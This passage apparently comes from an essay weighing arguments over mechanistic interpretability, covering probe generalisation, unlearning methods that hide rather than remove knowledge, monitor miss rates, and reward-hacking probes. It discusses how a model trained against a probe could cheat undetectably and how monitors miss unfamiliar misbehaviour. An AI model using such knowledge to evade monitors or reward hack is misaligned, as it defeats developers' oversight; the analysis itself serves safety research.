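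Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a more general argument in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before developing their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world. If they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years, they might have worked on something else. He thinks researchers who always ask about near-term impact steer themselves away from important discoveries.

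One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the risks from AI should generally prefer them. Another pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the research that made AI dangerous. The examples of Newton and Darwin leave out everyone who pursued a deep theory and found nothing. The two examples show that a ten-year limit would exclude some of the best research, but not that complete reverse engineering is part of that research. The argument does support having some people work on complete reverse engineering, which Nanda and his colleagues accept.

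### The case against the project

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the mistake is more basic than bad timing. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that capable networks are complex systems, like the weather or a human mind. Meteorologists don't forecast storms by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists don't start from single brain cells. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress a large model's parameters, which can take up a terabyte, into an explanation short enough to grasp. They recommend working from the top down by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then using those patterns to monitor and control the model.

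After Google DeepMind's announcement, Hendrycks said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. There is some evidence for his view. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction and Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions, both patterns of the kind he recommends, without first tracing any circuits.

The comparison with weather also supports the other side. Forecasters ignore single molecules, but they have a theory at the right level. Their programs solve equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, and physicists know why those equations hold for large numbers of molecules. The proposed mechanics of learning would fill a similar role for networks. Researchers have also found particular mechanisms despite the complexity of networks, such as the 28 neurons that Llama uses for several kinds of addition.

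A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that since nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, a more realistic aim is to be able to answer any single question about it, given enough time. To be certain of an answer, a person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Self-repair makes this a practical concern, because parts that seem irrelevant can become active when others fail. If researchers settle for answers that are probably right, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious.

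This is a good argument against promising certainty, but partial explanations can still be useful. Biologists can't rule out every unknown influence on a cell, yet they can test whether a proposed mechanism predicts what happens in new conditions. Working from the top down has the same problem, because a direction that researchers link to honesty in one set of conversations may represent something else in another.

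### When a tool meets a new case

Joshi and colleagues ask why a method that already works would need guarantees. They accept that some methods work. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, steering can make a model refuse, and probes can predict whether a statement is true. But other results did not hold when conditions changed. Edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone reworded the question, and probes failed on new kinds of text.

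Their own example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone trains a probe for sentiment on texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, such as happy film reviews and angry complaints about banks. Let *m* be 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and let *t* be 1 for films and −1 for banks. The probe might learn any mixture of the two:

$$\text{score}=a\,m+(1-a)\,t$$

In the training texts *m* always equals *t*, so the score equals *m* for any *a*. Every such probe is therefore perfect on these texts and on any others where *m* equals *t*. For a happy customer's letter about a bank, *m* is 1 and *t* is −1, so the score is 2*a* − 1. A probe that learned only sentiment (*a* = 1) gives 1, which is right, and one that learned only topic (*a* = 0) gives −1, which is wrong.

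More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these probes, but someone who understands the problem can look for texts in which sentiment and topic differ. If there are none, they can predict which texts the probe may get wrong. That is why Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what the evidence identifies. Knowing this lets developers rule out some failures before they release a model.

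They apply the same reasoning to proxy tasks. Success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They see the poor results of sparse probes on unfamiliar text as an instance of this problem, because the training examples didn't determine which features should carry over. They would keep autoencoders but improve how researchers constrain and evaluate them. Google DeepMind's team sensibly asks whether success on a task would convince them, but people can be convinced because they haven't thought of an alternative explanation.

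Unlearning gives a practical example. Developers may want a model to forget facts that would help someone carry out cyberattacks, and they usually check this by testing whether its accuracy on such questions has fallen. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models trained to forget. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the methods that worked on new questions seem to use something like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's answers when certain inputs activate it. A developer who saw only the test scores might conclude that the knowledge was gone, but one who knew about the mechanism could look for prompts that don't activate it.

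The possible cost of unfamiliar cases is easy to calculate. Suppose a monitor misses a share *m* of the kinds of misbehaviour that developers have tested it on, and a share *q* of the misbehaviour in real use is of other kinds. Without any knowledge of how the monitor will do on those, the most one can say about its overall miss rate is

$$r\le(1-q)\,m+q$$

If *m* is 0.1% and *q* is 5%, the monitor could miss up to about 5.1%. More testing on familiar kinds can reduce *m* but not *q*. Developers can't measure *q* in advance, and attackers will try to increase it.

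A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might explain a model's behaviour on every small region of its inputs and still have no explanation that covers them all. Pîslar and colleagues found something like this when they needed several algorithms to describe one network. Local explanations could be enough for safety if people could also tell which region a new input belongs to, and recognise inputs that belong to none. A full theory of the model would let them do both, but so would a well-tested account of where one tool works. Huang and colleagues' method for predicting whether a model's answers are right already benefits from knowing one mechanism per task.

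### Which uses can tolerate the gap

People often rely on things they don't fully understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't completely know how they work. This is acceptable partly because human bodies change little from one decade to the next, and an anaesthetist watches each patient and can respond within seconds. By contrast, AI developers change their models every few months, and a model may take thousands of actions before anyone reads them.

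The lack of a theory matters least in exploratory work. If researchers form a wrong hypothesis about a model from a feature, they lose some time and find the mistake when they test it. Joshi and colleagues agree that methods without guarantees may be good enough for this. The lack of a theory also matters less when steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, as long as the change is easy to reverse.

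It is also reasonable to use an interpretability tool as an extra monitor. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and that need little enough computation to run while the model works. If such a probe misses a new kind of cheating, the developer is no worse off than without the probe, provided nobody has removed another safeguard because of it. According to a course page from MAIA, a student group at MIT, Nanda holds a similar view. He expects that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and wants it to be one of several defences.

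Using the same probe to train a model is much riskier. Training rewards whatever lowers the probe's score, and a model can lower it by cheating less or by cheating in a way the probe doesn't detect. In 2025, Amodei recommended treating interpretability as a hidden test, and advised developers not to train on its results or consult it too often while adjusting a model. One of Gao's commenters thinks this problem limits how useful pragmatic tools can become, and hopes that deeper understanding would be harder for a model to evade. That is plausible, but no one has shown it for a frontier model.

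Developers shouldn't rely on a tool whose range of reliable use is unknown when a single miss could cause irreversible harm and no other safeguard would prevent it. One example is releasing a model capable of serious cyberattacks because a probe found no sign of harmful intent. Before the probe could justify that decision, the developers would have to say what it responds to, which kinds of intent it might miss, and why they expect the new model to resemble the models they tested the probe on. They would have to answer these questions again after each round of training, since training can change what the probe detects.
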